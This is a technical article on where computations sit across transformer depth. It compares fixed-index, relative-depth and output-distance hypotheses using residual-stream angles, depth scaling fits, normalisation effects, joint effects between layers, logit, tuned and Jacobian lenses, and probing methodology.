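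The first and last blocks made large turns in Pythia models of every depth, while the average turn in the middle shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of blocks. At that rate, the average would be about 17° in a 36-block model. If deeper models repeated the middle layers of shallower ones and added new layers after them, the repeated layers should turn as much as they did in the shallower models, but they turn less.

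Liu and colleagues also measured the angle between each block's update and the next. On a smooth path, neighbouring updates point in similar directions, but the angles in Pythia were large. This counts against a smooth path, but it does not rule out a jagged path in the infinite-depth limit, where relative depth still applies.

The updates can't be completely unrelated, though, if the middle layers are to change the state by a fixed total amount, however deep the network is. Unrelated updates of size 1/L would add up to only about 1/√L, so the middle of a very deep network would hardly change the state. Ensemble averaging therefore requires the updates to share a small common part.

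Large turns at the ends and shrinking turns between them suggest that a network's ends take a fixed number of blocks, while its middle can be divided into more or fewer steps. If each end is one block long, a computation a fraction m of the way through the middle is at most one block from k = mL. In the Pythia models, fixed ends of this size would therefore be almost impossible to distinguish from pure relative depth, except at the first and last blocks.

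The ends may be longer in other model families. Qwen-2.5 models gave similar results to Pythia, but in Meta's OPT models the last block didn't make a large turn on average. Liu and colleagues suggest that the last several OPT blocks share a fixed operation. If so, more computations in OPT should sit at a fixed distance from the output.

### What the loss adds

A second line of evidence comes from how well models predict text. Liu and colleagues split the prediction error, or loss, into parts for width w, depth L and number of training tokens D:

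loss = E + A/w^α + B/L^β + C/D^γ

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The data came from Chinchilla, a 2022 study that trained models of many sizes, and other researchers had reconstructed the individual results. After dropping the 40 points with the highest loss, Liu and colleagues fitted 203 points and found β = 1.2 ± 0.3. Leaving out the first and last layers, by using L − 2 instead of L, gave β = 1.1 ± 0.2. With β = 1, doubling the depth halves the depth-related part of the loss.

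The accounts predict different exponents for how the loss falls with depth L. On a smooth path, replacing a curve with a straight step gives each layer an error of about 1/L². If the L errors are independent, they add up to about 1/L^1.5, and since the loss depends on the square of the error, it falls as 1/L³. In an ensemble, each layer contributes an error of about 1/L, the total is about 1/√L, and the loss falls as 1/L.

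A fitted value of 1.2 ± 0.3 is far from 3. Resampling the data gave a mean of 1.01 with a standard deviation of 0.02, which is hard to reconcile with the original error of 0.3. The larger error estimate is safer because depth and width increased together in the Chinchilla models, so their effects are hard to separate.

Liu and colleagues tested this reasoning by training student networks with 6 to 48 blocks to imitate a teacher network with 128. The teacher's states followed a smooth path when all its blocks shared the same weights, and something like a random walk when each block had its own random weights.

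| Teacher | Training | Depth exponent β |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth path | Early | near 1 |
| Smooth path | Converged | near 3 |
| Random walk | By the end | near 1 |

The students of the random-walk teacher also resembled the Pythia models internally. Their blocks each turned the hidden state by a similar amount, which shrank as 1/L, and the updates from neighbouring blocks were almost unrelated.

The smooth teacher is a problem for the argument. When its output was sharply peaked on a few answers, its students' exponents also stayed near 1, because training was slow and hadn't finished. Continuations of text are often sharply peaked too, so an exponent near 1 in language models could come from ensemble averaging or from a smooth path that training hasn't yet fitted. Liu and colleagues favour averaging, and the weak correlation between neighbouring updates supports this, but they acknowledge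 that they can't strictly rule out other mechanisms.

### How normalisation weakens late layers

Angles also depend on the length of the state. Most current language models use pre-normalisation, in which each sublayer reads a normalised copy of the residual stream and adds its output to the original. The residual vector can keep growing from layer to layer, and the longer it is, the less the same output turns it.

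*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) uses simple arithmetic to explain why later blocks need larger outputs. If k blocks each add an independent vector of length 1, the sum has length about √k, so the next block must write something of about that length to overwrite what is there.

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* that the growth of the residual stream leaves many late layers nearly useless. A small change to a block's input passes through the skip connection and also changes what the block adds to the stream. Normalisation divides the second effect by the size of the stream, so as the stream grows, that effect shrinks and the block comes close to copying its input. Their proof allows the stream's variance to grow at any rate between linear and exponential in depth, and the problem is worst when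 growth is close to exponential.

Sun and colleagues removed single layers from Llama 2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models and found that many layers beyond the eighteenth made little difference to scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. BERT-Large, which normalises after each addition rather than before each sublayer, showed the opposite pattern, with more damage from removing late layers. The cleanest evidence is that the same reversal appeared between two 130-million-parameter models they trained to differ only in their normalisation. Being late in the network therefore isn't enough to make a layer weak.

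The training procedure also affects how much a model uses its late layers. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) reports greater use in models whose depth increased during training. Sun and colleagues' remedy is to divide the normalised input of layer k by √k.

Srivastava and Kanan (2026) dispute that the growth is a defect. In *LayerRoPE*, they examined the learned weights in the normalisation step of 16 models and found that the weights grow and change direction steadily with depth. They interpret this as a code for the layer's position. But a pattern within single networks can't show whether the code follows absolute layer, relative depth or distance from the output.

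Srivastava and Kanan also trained narrow networks with 48 to 512 layers. Their own method, which lets the stream grow and adjusts how strongly each block reads and writes, had the lowest loss at every depth. Sun and colleagues' remedy stopped helping beyond 96 layers, while ordinary pre-normalisation kept improving up to 256.

A growing stream can make a measurement favour one of the three hypotheses even when no layer does anything distinctive. Suppose every block adds an independent vector of length 1, and ignore the embedding. Three reasonable measurements then give three different answers:

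| Measurement | Value after k blocks | First k that passes | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next block turns the state by less than 15° | arctan(1/√k) | 14 | Fixed index |
| The state is within 45° of the final state | arccos √(k/L) | L/2 | Relative depth |
| The state is within a distance of 3 of the final state | √(L − k) | L − 9 | Output distance |

Anyone who measures a depth effect from the geometry of the stream should compare it with this baseline. For the Pythia angles, it predicts that turns shrink steadily from early to late blocks and that their average falls roughly as 1/√L. Liu and colleagues instead found fairly even turns, an average that fell closer to 1/L, and little change in the state's length across the middle blocks. A growing stream alone therefore doesn't explain their result. Width could explain part of it, because the deeper Pythia models are mostly wider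 too.

### Why a small turn doesn't identify a function

A small turn of the state can change the answer, and a large one can have no effect of interest, because the state has hundreds or thousands of dimensions and the difference between "Poland" and "Warsaw" may take up only a few of them. An average over two million tokens also hides blocks that matter a lot for a few kinds of text.

Liu and colleagues accept that their measurements don't show what individual layers do. They suggest that the middle layers may form several groups, each made up of similar layers and doing a different job. To illustrate this, they repeated the "Space Needle" experiment of Meng and colleagues on Pythia 12B. Restoring clean states helped most in two separate regions, an earlier one at the subject's tokens and a later one where the model produces "Seattle".

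Groups would restore part of compositional assembly, because the later group depends on the earlier one's results, but they leave open where each computation would sit in a deeper model. For example, the 22 middle blocks of a 24-block model might form two groups of 11. In a 48-block model, both groups might grow to 23 blocks, keeping the boundary near the halfway point. Or the earlier group might stay at 11 blocks while the later one grows to 35, keeping the boundary at k = 12. The turns could be small and even in both cases.

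Liu and colleagues expect the groups to grow in proportion, but the angles don't show whether they do. A test would have to locate the boundary between two known functions in models of different depths.

### Layers that depend on each other

Ensemble averaging works best when layers make their contributions independently. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured how far they do. If g(h) is what a block writes when it receives the state h, then the effect of block i on a later block j is

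gⱼ(h + gᵢ(h)) − gⱼ(h)

This is the difference between what block j writes after block i has acted and what it would have written without block i. If the blocks are independent, the difference is zero. Kim and Lim divide the length of this difference by the length of what block j actually writes. For larger sets of blocks, they subtract the effects of all smaller sets, which leaves only the effect that needs all the blocks together.

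They applied this to sets of two to six neighbouring blocks in five Pythia models, OLMo 1B and Amber 7B. In all 35 combinations of model and set size, the dependence was stronger later in training than at the start. The table gives the values for Pythia before training and after about 134 billion tokens.

| Model | Blocks | Pairs, before | Pairs, after | Sets of six, before | Sets of six, after |
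|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 16 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 1.38 |
| 410M | 24 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 1.23 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.81 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 1.40 |

The values can exceed 1, since they aren't shares of a block's output. Before training, the values for pairs fall almost exactly as 1/√L, as expected for a random walk. After training, they fall more slowly than the turns do. Between the 1B and 1.4B models, which have the same width, the value drops from 0.69 to 0.58, while a 1/L rule would give 0.46. For sets of six, there is no clear trend with depth. So deeper models take smaller steps, but their neighbouring layers don't become independent nearly as quickly as the steps shrink.

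The dependence also affects predictions. Kim and Lim removed the joint effect of three neighbouring blocks from Pythia 6.9B and found that its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by a factor of 809. Removing a random vector of the same length raised it by a factor of 2. In Amber the two factors were much closer, at 1.8 and 1.05. A random vector is a fairly weak comparison, because most random directions probably have little to do with what later layers read. Still, removing the joint effect raised perplexity more than removing the random vector in all 35 cases.

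This is hard to reconcile with a middle made of independent, interchangeable layers. It fits better with groups of layers that overlap in function but still respond to one another. However, Kim and Lim found that pairs of layers with more similar representations tended to depend on each other less, which is compatible with averaging in parts of the network. They measured only neighbouring layers, so dependence between distant groups remains largely unknown.

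Their results also provide a small test of location. The set of four neighbouring blocks with the strongest joint effect was at layers 2 to 5 in the 16-block Pythia model, at 5 to 8 and 1 to 4 in the two 24-block models, and at 2 to 5 and 3 to 6 in the two 32-block models. The set is about 10 blocks from the output in the 16-block model and about 26 in the 32-block models, which rules out a constant output distance for this measurement in Pythia. It is harder to choose between fixed index and relative depth, because under relative depth, doubling the depth from 16 to 32 should move the start of the set only from layer 2 to about layer 4, and the two 24-block models differ by four layers. In Amber, which also has 32 blocks, the strongest set was at layers 27 to 30, so the early position may be specific to the Pythia family.

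## Measuring when a prediction forms with the logit lens and trained lenses

Angles and joint effects show how strongly blocks change the stream, but not which token the model is moving towards. A lens estimates that token from the state after each block. The emergence layer is the first k at which the answer passes a chosen threshold. The method needs no labelled data, but it is difficult to use for studying depth because it reuses the network's last step, which ties every reading to the output end.

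### How the logit lens works

Write u(j) for everything that block j adds to the stream. Because blocks only add, the model's final token scores are the same expression for any k:

W · norm(h(k) + u(k+1) + … + u(L))

Here W is the unembedding and norm is the final normalisation. The logit lens leaves out the blocks still to come:

W · norm(h(k))

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the logit lens as setting the updates from the remaining blocks to zero. To use it, a researcher runs the prompt once, saves the state after every block at the position just before the answer, applies the lens and a softmax to each state, and compares the resulting distributions.

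The 2020 post *interpreting GPT* applied the logit lens to GPT-2 XL, using the abstract of the GPT-3 paper as input. After "model with 175", the early guess was "million" and the final prediction was a comma (the abstract has "billion"). After "an aut", an early guess completed the word as "autoreceptor", and a later one as "autoregressive". The guesses usually went from nonsense to words of roughly the right kind, and then to better guesses.

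Researchers mostly use three measures to turn these distributions into an emergence layer:

- The rank of the model's final answer among all the tokens at layer k, where 1 is the top.
- The top-5 overlap, which is the share of the five likeliest tokens at layer k that are also among the five likeliest at the end.
- The KL divergence from the final distribution p to the lens distribution q, which is Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v)) over all tokens v. It is zero only when the two are identical.

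All three compare a layer with the model's own output. One can also compare it with the correct answer, which can give a very different result. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) found that Phi-4-Reasoning, a 40-block model from Microsoft, ranked the right answer first for up to 50% of their hardest problems at intermediate layers but only 10% at the last layer. The top token there was often a blank line to fill in. They suspect this happened because the prompts lacked the format the model was trained to expect.

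### What the lens fixes in advance

At k = L there are no updates left to drop, so the logit lens equals the output exactly. Whatever the model has learned, the final answer has rank 1, the overlap is complete and the KL divergence is zero, so every curve converges there.

Whether this favours the output-distance hypothesis depends on the threshold. Suppose each block reduces the KL divergence between the lens distribution and the output by 0.25 bits, so that it starts at 6 bits in a 24-block model and 12 bits in a 48-block one. The divergence falls to half its maximum at k = 12 and k = 24, which is the same relative depth in both models. But it falls to 1 bit at k = 20 and k = 44, which is four blocks from the output in both.

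The second problem is that W can only decode information in the form that the last layer uses. *interpreting GPT* points out that a network could rotate its vectors at every layer, do exactly the same computation as GPT-2, and give meaningless lens readings. According to the post, GPT-2 doesn't do this because skip connections make it easy to leave the stream's coordinates alone, and the usual penalty on large weights encourages many small changes over a few large ones. Both make such rotations less likely but don't rule them out.

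This can produce a false result about depth. For example, a 24-block model might work out "Warsaw" at k = 8 and a 48-block model at k = 16, with both keeping it in a form that W can't read until the third block from the end converts it. The lens would then show "Warsaw" at k = 22 and k = 46. Plotted against the number of blocks, those points lie on a line with a slope of 1, even though both models computed the answer a third of the way through. The lens correctly shows when the answer becomes readable by the unembedding, but that is later than when the model computed it.

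Something like this probably happened in the post's own example. The prompt contains the phrase "when people say plasma" and ends by repeating it without its last word. GPT-2 XL correctly predicted "plasma", but the lens showed it only in the very last layers. At the first "plasma", the word kept an unusually high rank through the layers. So the information needed for the copy was available at another position well before the lens showed the answer at the last position. *PatchLens* (2026) adds the opposite caution, that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first in the middle of the network.

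The logit lens works much worse on some models than on GPT-2. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often just the input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 blocks, the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. They also measured the lens's bias by averaging its distribution over many texts and comparing that with the model's average output. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by around 4 to 5 bits, whereas the average outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by 0.0068 bits. Comparing these families by the layer where predictions emerge would therefore largely measure how well the lens works on each family's middle layers.

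### Training a correction for each layer

The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues inserts a trained matrix A and vector b before the logit lens, with a separate pair for each layer:

W · norm(A(k)h(k) + b(k))

The matrix A converts the coordinates of layer k into those of the last layer, and the vector b stands in for the average contribution of the skipped blocks. Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts A and b to minimise the KL divergence from the model's final distribution to the lens distribution. It starts with A as the identity matrix and runs for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each.

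The logit lens failed before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, but on the same text the tuned lens gave sensible predictions in the earlier layers too. Across the models Belrose and colleagues tried, the tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted text better. They also checked that it wasn't relying on features irrelevant to the model, by removing from the model the directions that mattered most to the lens. These directions also tended to matter a lot to the model's output.

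But the training target gives the tuned lens a bias of its own. The lens is trained to predict the model's final output from an early state, so it can learn to anticipate computation that later blocks still have to do. For example, "Lincoln" often follows "Abraham", and *Darkness Visible* (2026), a study of a 12-block model, reports that the prediction "Lincoln" is settled from the first block on. A trained lens could learn that link even if the first block had only passed on the identity of the word "Abraham". Belrose and colleagues argue that training on the model's output, rather than the true next word, stops the lens from learning information the model doesn't have. That is reasonable, but a lens at layer 5 could still learn to predict a result that the model doesn't compute until layer 15.

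Common words cause a simpler form of the problem. When the state contains little information about the next token, the lens minimises its error by returning roughly the average output, whose top token is something like "the" or a comma. Whenever the model's final prediction is "the", that prediction will seem to have formed at the first layer.

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in Pythia 6.9B. The ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the tuned lens's top guesses at the first layer, compared with about a third of the final predictions, and the model later replaced almost 80% of those early guesses. To test whether the lens's training caused this, they trained new lenses that updated on the most common token a thousand times less often, and that token still dominated the early layers. They conclude that the guesses reflect what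 the early states contain. The test does make it less likely that the pattern is an artifact of how the lens was trained. But if the lens would make the same guess for almost any text, the guess isn't evidence that the model has used this particular text, whatever caused it.

Belrose and colleagues include the model's last block in their published lenses for GPT-Neo, because that helps, but leave it out for GPT-2 and Pythia. With the last block included, an uncorrected lens already equals the output at k = L − 1. Comparing model families across the two kinds of lens can therefore shift one family's results by a block relative to another's, which matters for claims about distance from the output.

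### A lens based on later effects

A newer method, the Jacobian lens, doesn't train a map to imitate the output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, on the Transformer Circuits Thread, computes how a small change to the state at layer k would change the last-layer state at the same position and at every later one, and averages this over a thousand prompts. The average is a matrix J(k), and the lens is

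W · norm(J(k)h(k))

Because J(k) includes effects on later positions, its top tokens are words the model is inclined to say at some point, not necessarily next. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports an example in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 is asked to count to five while introspecting. In the middle layers, the top tokens include words such as "halfway" and "thoughts", which are in neither the prompt nor the answer. The next token dominates only in the final few layers.

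At k = L, a change to the state affects only its own position, so J(L) is a multiple of the identity matrix. The normalisation removes the multiple, so the lens's prediction equals the model's output. The Jacobian lens therefore has the same fixed endpoint as the other two lenses.

The paper describes the readings as noisy in "roughly the first third" of the model and tied to the next token in "the final few layers". The first is a claim about relative depth and the second about distance from the output, but readings from one model aren't enough to test either claim.

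The Jacobian lens may not transfer to small models. A forum post, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, found that it ranked the answer worse than the plain logit lens at all 11 layers tested. The post also found that a constant part of the scores, shared by both lenses, correlated with token frequency at about 0.66. Removing it moved the answer's average rank at the first layer from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the Jacobian lens. The logit lens still ranked the answer better, but a rule such as "the answer is in the top 100" would have given a different emergence layer.

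### How much the threshold and the lens matter

*Darkness Visible* gives the accuracy of both lenses at every layer of its 12-block model, over 204,800 tokens. Accuracy here means how often the top token is the actual next token, which is 39.0% at the output. Choosing different thresholds on those curves gives these emergence layers:

| Accuracy threshold | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
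| 10% | k = 7 | k = 3 |
| 20% | k = 9 | k = 8 |
| 30% | k = 11 | k = 10 |

At the lowest threshold, changing the lens shifts the estimate of where the prediction forms from 0.58 of the depth to 0.25. At the higher thresholds, it shifts the estimate by only one block, because the two lenses' curves converge to the same endpoint. Results at high thresholds therefore look robust to the choice of lens partly because the curves have little room to differ there.

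The result also depends on whether one records the first layer where the correct token ranks top or the layer from which it stays there. In the same data, the tuned lens ranked the correct token top at some layer for about 47% of tokens, but it stayed there through the final layer for only 39%, so at least 8% were right at some layer and then lost. Kongmanee (2025), in *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers*, used the logit lens to record both layers in the 12-block GPT-2 on a task where the model had to find the answer in one of several documents. Moving that document to the middle of the prompt barely changed the layer where the correct token first ranked top, but the token then took many more layers to stay there.

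The two lenses sometimes give similar results. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) replaced the logit lens with a tuned lens in one analysis and found little change, but it tested only one random seed and some of the layers. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found a larger difference when it used the lenses to choose a layer for steering, which means adding a vector to the stream to push the model towards an answer. In the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B, the layer chosen with the logit lens was the best or nearly the best for four of five types of question, compared with one of five for the tuned lens. For analogies, the tuned lens gave layer 21 instead of 24, and steering at layer 21 had 8% of the best layer's effect. The tuned lens estimates the final prediction with less bias, but it was the worse guide here, probably because the logit lens measures the same directions that the steering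 uses.

### Which tokens the average includes

Predictions of different tokens form at very different depths in the same model. Gupta and colleagues used tuned lenses on four models and recorded the first layer at which the final prediction reached a given rank. In Pythia 6.9B, determiners such as "the" first reached rank 1 around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. The order was the same when they used the last layer at which the prediction crossed the rank threshold.

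When Pythia 6.9B answered factual questions, a one-token answer became the top prediction around layer 15. For three-token answers such as "New York City", the first token did so around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. This makes sense because "City" is easy to predict once "New York" is in the text.

In Llama 3 8B, predictions of determiners also formed around layer 5, but this model has 32 blocks too, so the match doesn't help decide between absolute layer, relative depth and distance from the output.

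The mix of tokens in a sample can create an apparent difference in depth. If determiners emerge at layer 5 and content words at layer 20, a sample with 40% determiners has an average emergence layer of 14, and one with 50% has an average of 12.5. If a smaller model predicts common words more often than a larger one, its average would be earlier even if each type of word emerged in the same place in both. A tokenizer that splits names into more pieces would have a similar effect, because the later pieces emerge early. Comparing models on one fixed list of single-token answers avoids both problems.

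### Effective depth in the Qwen2.5 models

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, provide layer numbers for models of several depths, which makes a direct test of the hypotheses possible. Effective depth is the layer at which a model seems to pass from building up features to refining its prediction. They measured it in models from the Qwen2.5 family, made by Alibaba, with 28, 48 and 64 blocks, using three definitions:

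- The overlap measure gives the first layer at which the logit lens's top-5 overlap with the output exceeds 0.3.
- The KL measure gives the layer at which the lens's KL divergence from the output falls below half of its maximum.
- The cosine measure uses no lens. It compares the direction of each layer's update with the direction of the stream, where a negative value means that the update partly erases what is there and a positive one means that it strengthens it. The effective depth is where the average changes from negative to positive.

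Hu and colleagues applied each measure to three sets of problems: HellaSwag (everyday language understanding), GSM8K (school arithmetic) and AIME24 (a mathematics competition). They conclude that larger models have more effective layers but that the ratio of effective depth to total depth stays about the same, although they note that it rises slightly with model size for the two lens measures.

A constant distance from the output would make relative depth rise slightly as models get deeper. If a computation always sits 2.75 blocks from the end, its relative depth is 0.90 in a 28-block model, 0.94 with 48 blocks and 0.96 with 64. Fitting the line k = a + bL can distinguish a constant distance from a constant relative depth, which the ratios alone can't do.

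The line fits below are new calculations from the numbers Hu and colleagues published for the four base models, two of which have 28 blocks; their paper doesn't include such fits. Hu and colleagues number layers from zero, so k is their effective depth plus one. Each line has one fitted number, either the fraction of the depth or the distance from the end. The last two columns give the typical (root-mean-square) error, in blocks, of the best line of each kind.

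| Measure | Problems | k at L = 28, 28, 48, 64 | Slope b | Error, relative depth | Error, output distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | HellaSwag | 24, 25, 46, 62 | 1.05 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Overlap | GSM8K | 24, 25, 46, 60 | 1.00 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Overlap | AIME24 | 24, 25, 46, 61 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| KL | HellaSwag | 21, 24, 41, 61 | 1.05 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| KL | GSM8K | 23, 24, 41, 58 | 0.95 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
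| KL | AIME24 | 24, 24, 43, 60 | 0.99 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Cosine | HellaSwag | 17, 17, 28, 44 | 0.72 | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| Cosine | GSM8K | 17, 12, 31, 47 | 0.89 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Cosine | AIME24 | 17, 17, 31, 47 | 0.82 | 2.4 | 3.0 |

The fixed-index hypothesis fits poorly in every case, with errors of 11 to 16 blocks. Output distance fits best on all three sets of problems under both lens measures. On HellaSwag, the overlap measure gives 4, 3, 2 and 2 remaining blocks, which is close to constant although the depth more than doubles. Setting k to the effective depth without adding one would not change which of the two lines fits better in any row.

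The cosine measure favours relative depth on HellaSwag and AIME24, but output distance on GSM8K. The GSM8K and AIME24 rows differ only in the second 28-block model, which is at k = 12 in one and k = 17 in the other. Because one model's score on one set of problems can change the conclusion, the measure is weak evidence for either view.

The results for the lens measures are more consistent, but consistency across problem sets is weak evidence because the same four models appear each time. The results are also what one would expect from measures that have to converge at the output. The KL measure is the more informative of the two because a half-maximum threshold would give relative depth if convergence were spread evenly over the network. It gave output distance instead, so convergence in these models is probably concentrated near the end.

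The data have other weaknesses. The four models have only three distinct depths. Both 28-block models are specialised for mathematics, while the deeper two are general models, so any effect of specialisation can't be separated from the effect of depth. With four models, the 95% interval around the slope for the cosine measure on HellaSwag is about ±0.34, which includes 1. The interval for the overlap measure is narrower, about ±0.09, but a slope of 1 differs by only 0.05 from the 0.95 that relative depth predicts for such a late event.

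The variation between models of equal depth is large compared with the gap between the predictions of relative depth and output distance. Among the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, the two with 28 blocks reach the overlap threshold on HellaSwag at k = 24 and k = 27. If a 28-block model reaches the threshold at k = 24.5, relative depth predicts k = 56 in the 64-block model and output distance predicts k = 60.5. That gap of 4.5 blocks is only 1.5 times the three-block difference between the 28-block models, which depth can't explain.

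The thresholds of 0.3 and one half are arbitrary, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. A threshold can also fail badly. For a 28-block model that DeepSeek fine-tuned to write out long reasoning, the KL measure gives an effective depth of 20 on HellaSwag and 24 on AIME24 but 1 on GSM8K, apparently because the divergence dipped below half its maximum at the second block.

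Protein language models, which predict amino acids instead of words, offer some indirect support for a late stage of convergence. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) applied tuned lenses to ESM2 models of different sizes and found that in the larger ones, agreement with the final top prediction rose most sharply in the last layers. The paper didn't estimate how many blocks this stage takes, so the stage could still occupy a fixed fraction of the network.

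### When the task or fine-tuning moves the emergence layer

Curth and colleagues question Hu and colleagues' conclusion that harder problems don't need more layers. Hu and colleagues averaged over all the tokens in an answer. The results of Gupta and colleagues suggest that this could hide a difference, because many of those tokens are easy even when the problem is hard.

Curth and colleagues instead used short family stories that end just before a single-token answer. In one story, Michael has a son called John, and John has a sister named Elizabeth, so Elizabeth is Michael's "daughter". They varied the difficulty by requiring between two and ten relations to be combined, with 100 stories at each level. They then applied the logit lens at the last position in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama models.

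In every model, the lens began to give high probability to family words as a group about two thirds of the way through. The point differed between model families but was consistent within each. This looks like evidence for relative depth, and the GPT-2 family is a demanding test because its models range from 12 to 48 blocks. At two thirds of the way through, the smallest model has 4 blocks left and the largest has 16. If the largest also had only 4 blocks left, it would reach this point at 0.92 of its depth.

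That conflicts with the slopes near 1 from Qwen2.5, although both studies used the logit lens. The most likely reason is that they measured different events. Narrowing the prediction to family words is an earlier and easier step than matching the five most likely tokens of the final output. The results would be consistent if the kind of answer emerged at a fixed relative depth and the final choice emerged near the end. But the figure of "about two thirds" comes from summarising curves without fitting a line to them, and Pythia's curves were irregular, so the study could have missed a moderate departure from relative depth.

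In some of the larger models, including Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the answers to easier stories began to emerge several layers earlier than the answers to harder ones. In most smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for every level of difficulty, but these models did poorly overall, so there may have been too few correct answers to reveal a difference. If the difference exists only in large models, a regression across model sizes will give a lower slope for easy stories than for hard ones.

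Curth and colleagues then fine-tuned the GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 of these stories, either by changing all the weights or with LoRA, which trains small additions to selected weights (here, only those of the attention sublayers). Both methods taught the models to solve stories of the lengths used in training. After LoRA, family words became readable at about the same depth as before. Full fine-tuning made them readable much earlier, especially in the larger models, and also made the answers to harder stories emerge later than those to easier ones.

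Within each model, the number of blocks was the same before and after fine-tuning, so none of the three hypotheses can account for the shift. The position at which the unembedding can decode an answer depends partly on what training requires of the layers in between. The fully fine-tuned models had to predict only one word per story, and they lost the ability to model ordinary text. Their perplexity on Wikipedia articles rose from between 9 and 24 to above 1,000. A model that no longer has to predict general text can put the answer in its final form early. Because the shift was larger in larger models, full fine-tuning would also tend to lower a slope measured across the family.

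### Checks before fitting a line

The logit lens is easiest to test at the endpoint, k = L, where it should reproduce the model's output to within rounding error. If it doesn't, the likely cause is a normalisation that was left out or applied twice. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* reports a score of 0.002 at the last layer of a Qwen model, which a tuned lens raised to 0.576. A score that low needs an explanation before anyone interprets the earlier layers.

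The slope should then be computed for both the first and the last crossing of several thresholds, including absolute ones, such as 1 bit of KL divergence, and ones relative to the curve's own range, such as half its maximum. If the absolute thresholds give a slope of 1 and the relative ones give a slope equal to the average relative depth, as in the example with 0.25 bits per block, the choice of threshold determined the result. An intermediate slope that hardly changes with the threshold is less likely to be an artifact of that choice.

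Comparing the logit lens with a tuned lens helps locate the source of an output-distance result. If the logit lens gives a slope near 1 and the tuned lens gives a clearly lower one, the information was probably present earlier and only its conversion stays close to the output. If both give a slope near 1 at a low threshold, where their results can differ, the case for output distance is stronger. Each model's tuned lens should be trained on the same amount of text, because an undertrained lens makes answers seem to emerge late.

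Comparing the target with a control token helps rule out readings that come from word frequency. For the prompt about Poland, one could track the log-probability of "Warsaw" minus that of "Prague", a similar word that the prompt gives no reason to expect. Subtracting the same difference measured on a prompt about the Czech Republic is better still, because any general bias in the lens toward "Warsaw" over "Prague" mostly cancels. The emergence layer is then the first k at which the country in the prompt changes which capital the lens gives the higher probability.

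## Measuring where information can be read with probes and layer-to-layer maps

A lens can only show information that bears on the output tokens. Henry notes that a logit lens can't naturally track properties that have no word of their own, such as whether a sentence sounds credible, so researchers train probes to locate them. A probe needs labelled examples, but it doesn't use the model's unembedding, so its curve doesn't have to converge at the output. This removes one bias towards the output-distance hypothesis, although the choice of landmark and axis can introduce others.

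### Running a probe at every layer

The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect examples that have the property and matched examples that don't, and set some aside for testing.
2. Run each example through the model once and save the state at one chosen token position for every k from 0 to L.
3. Train a separate probe for each k, using the same kind of probe, the same training examples and the same settings.
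4. Score each probe on the test examples and plot the score against k.
5. Repeat the procedure with shuffled labels to see what score chance alone produces. Compare the real curve with its value at k = 0 to see how much the token itself gives away.

Related examples should stay on the same side of the train-test split. Henry uses pairs of sentences that differ by small edits. If one sentence in a pair were in the training set and the other in the test set, the probe could score well by recognising a near-copy. That would raise the scores at many layers and flatten the curve.

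Each layer needs its own probe because the direction that represents a concept changes between layers. Henry estimated this direction by subtracting the average state without the concept from the average state with it. Across 29 models and 17 concepts, the directions at the start and end of a region where a concept forms had an average cosine of only 0.285 (1 would mean no change). In seven models, estimates from two halves of the data at the same layer had a cosine of about 0.97, so sampling noise probably explains little of the change. But that check used the layer where the concept is clearest, and estimates from earlier layers may be noisier.

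A probe trained at layer 10 can fail at layer 20 even if the information is still there. If someone trains one probe at the halfway point of each model and applies it to all the other layers, the scores will probably be highest near the halfway point in every model, and the information will appear to sit at the same relative depth in each.

### Onset, peak and plateau

Three landmarks on a probe's curve answer three different questions:

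| Landmark | Definition | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | The first k at which the score passes a threshold | When does the information first become readable? |
| Peak | The k with the highest score | Where is the information easiest to read? |
| Start of the plateau | The first k from which the score stays close to its maximum | When has the model finished making it readable? |

The landmarks can move differently when L changes, and the peak is the least reliable of them when the curve is flat. Suppose accuracy rises from 50% at k = 4 to 95% at k = 12 and stays there until the output, in both a 24-block and a 48-block model. The onset and the start of the plateau have the same k in both models, as the fixed-index hypothesis predicts. But with 500 test examples, each accuracy has a standard error of about one percentage point, so the highest-scoring layer on the plateau is random. On average,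 it will be about k = 18 in the shallower model and k = 30 in the deeper one, which gives the peak a slope of 0.5 even though the computation hasn't moved.

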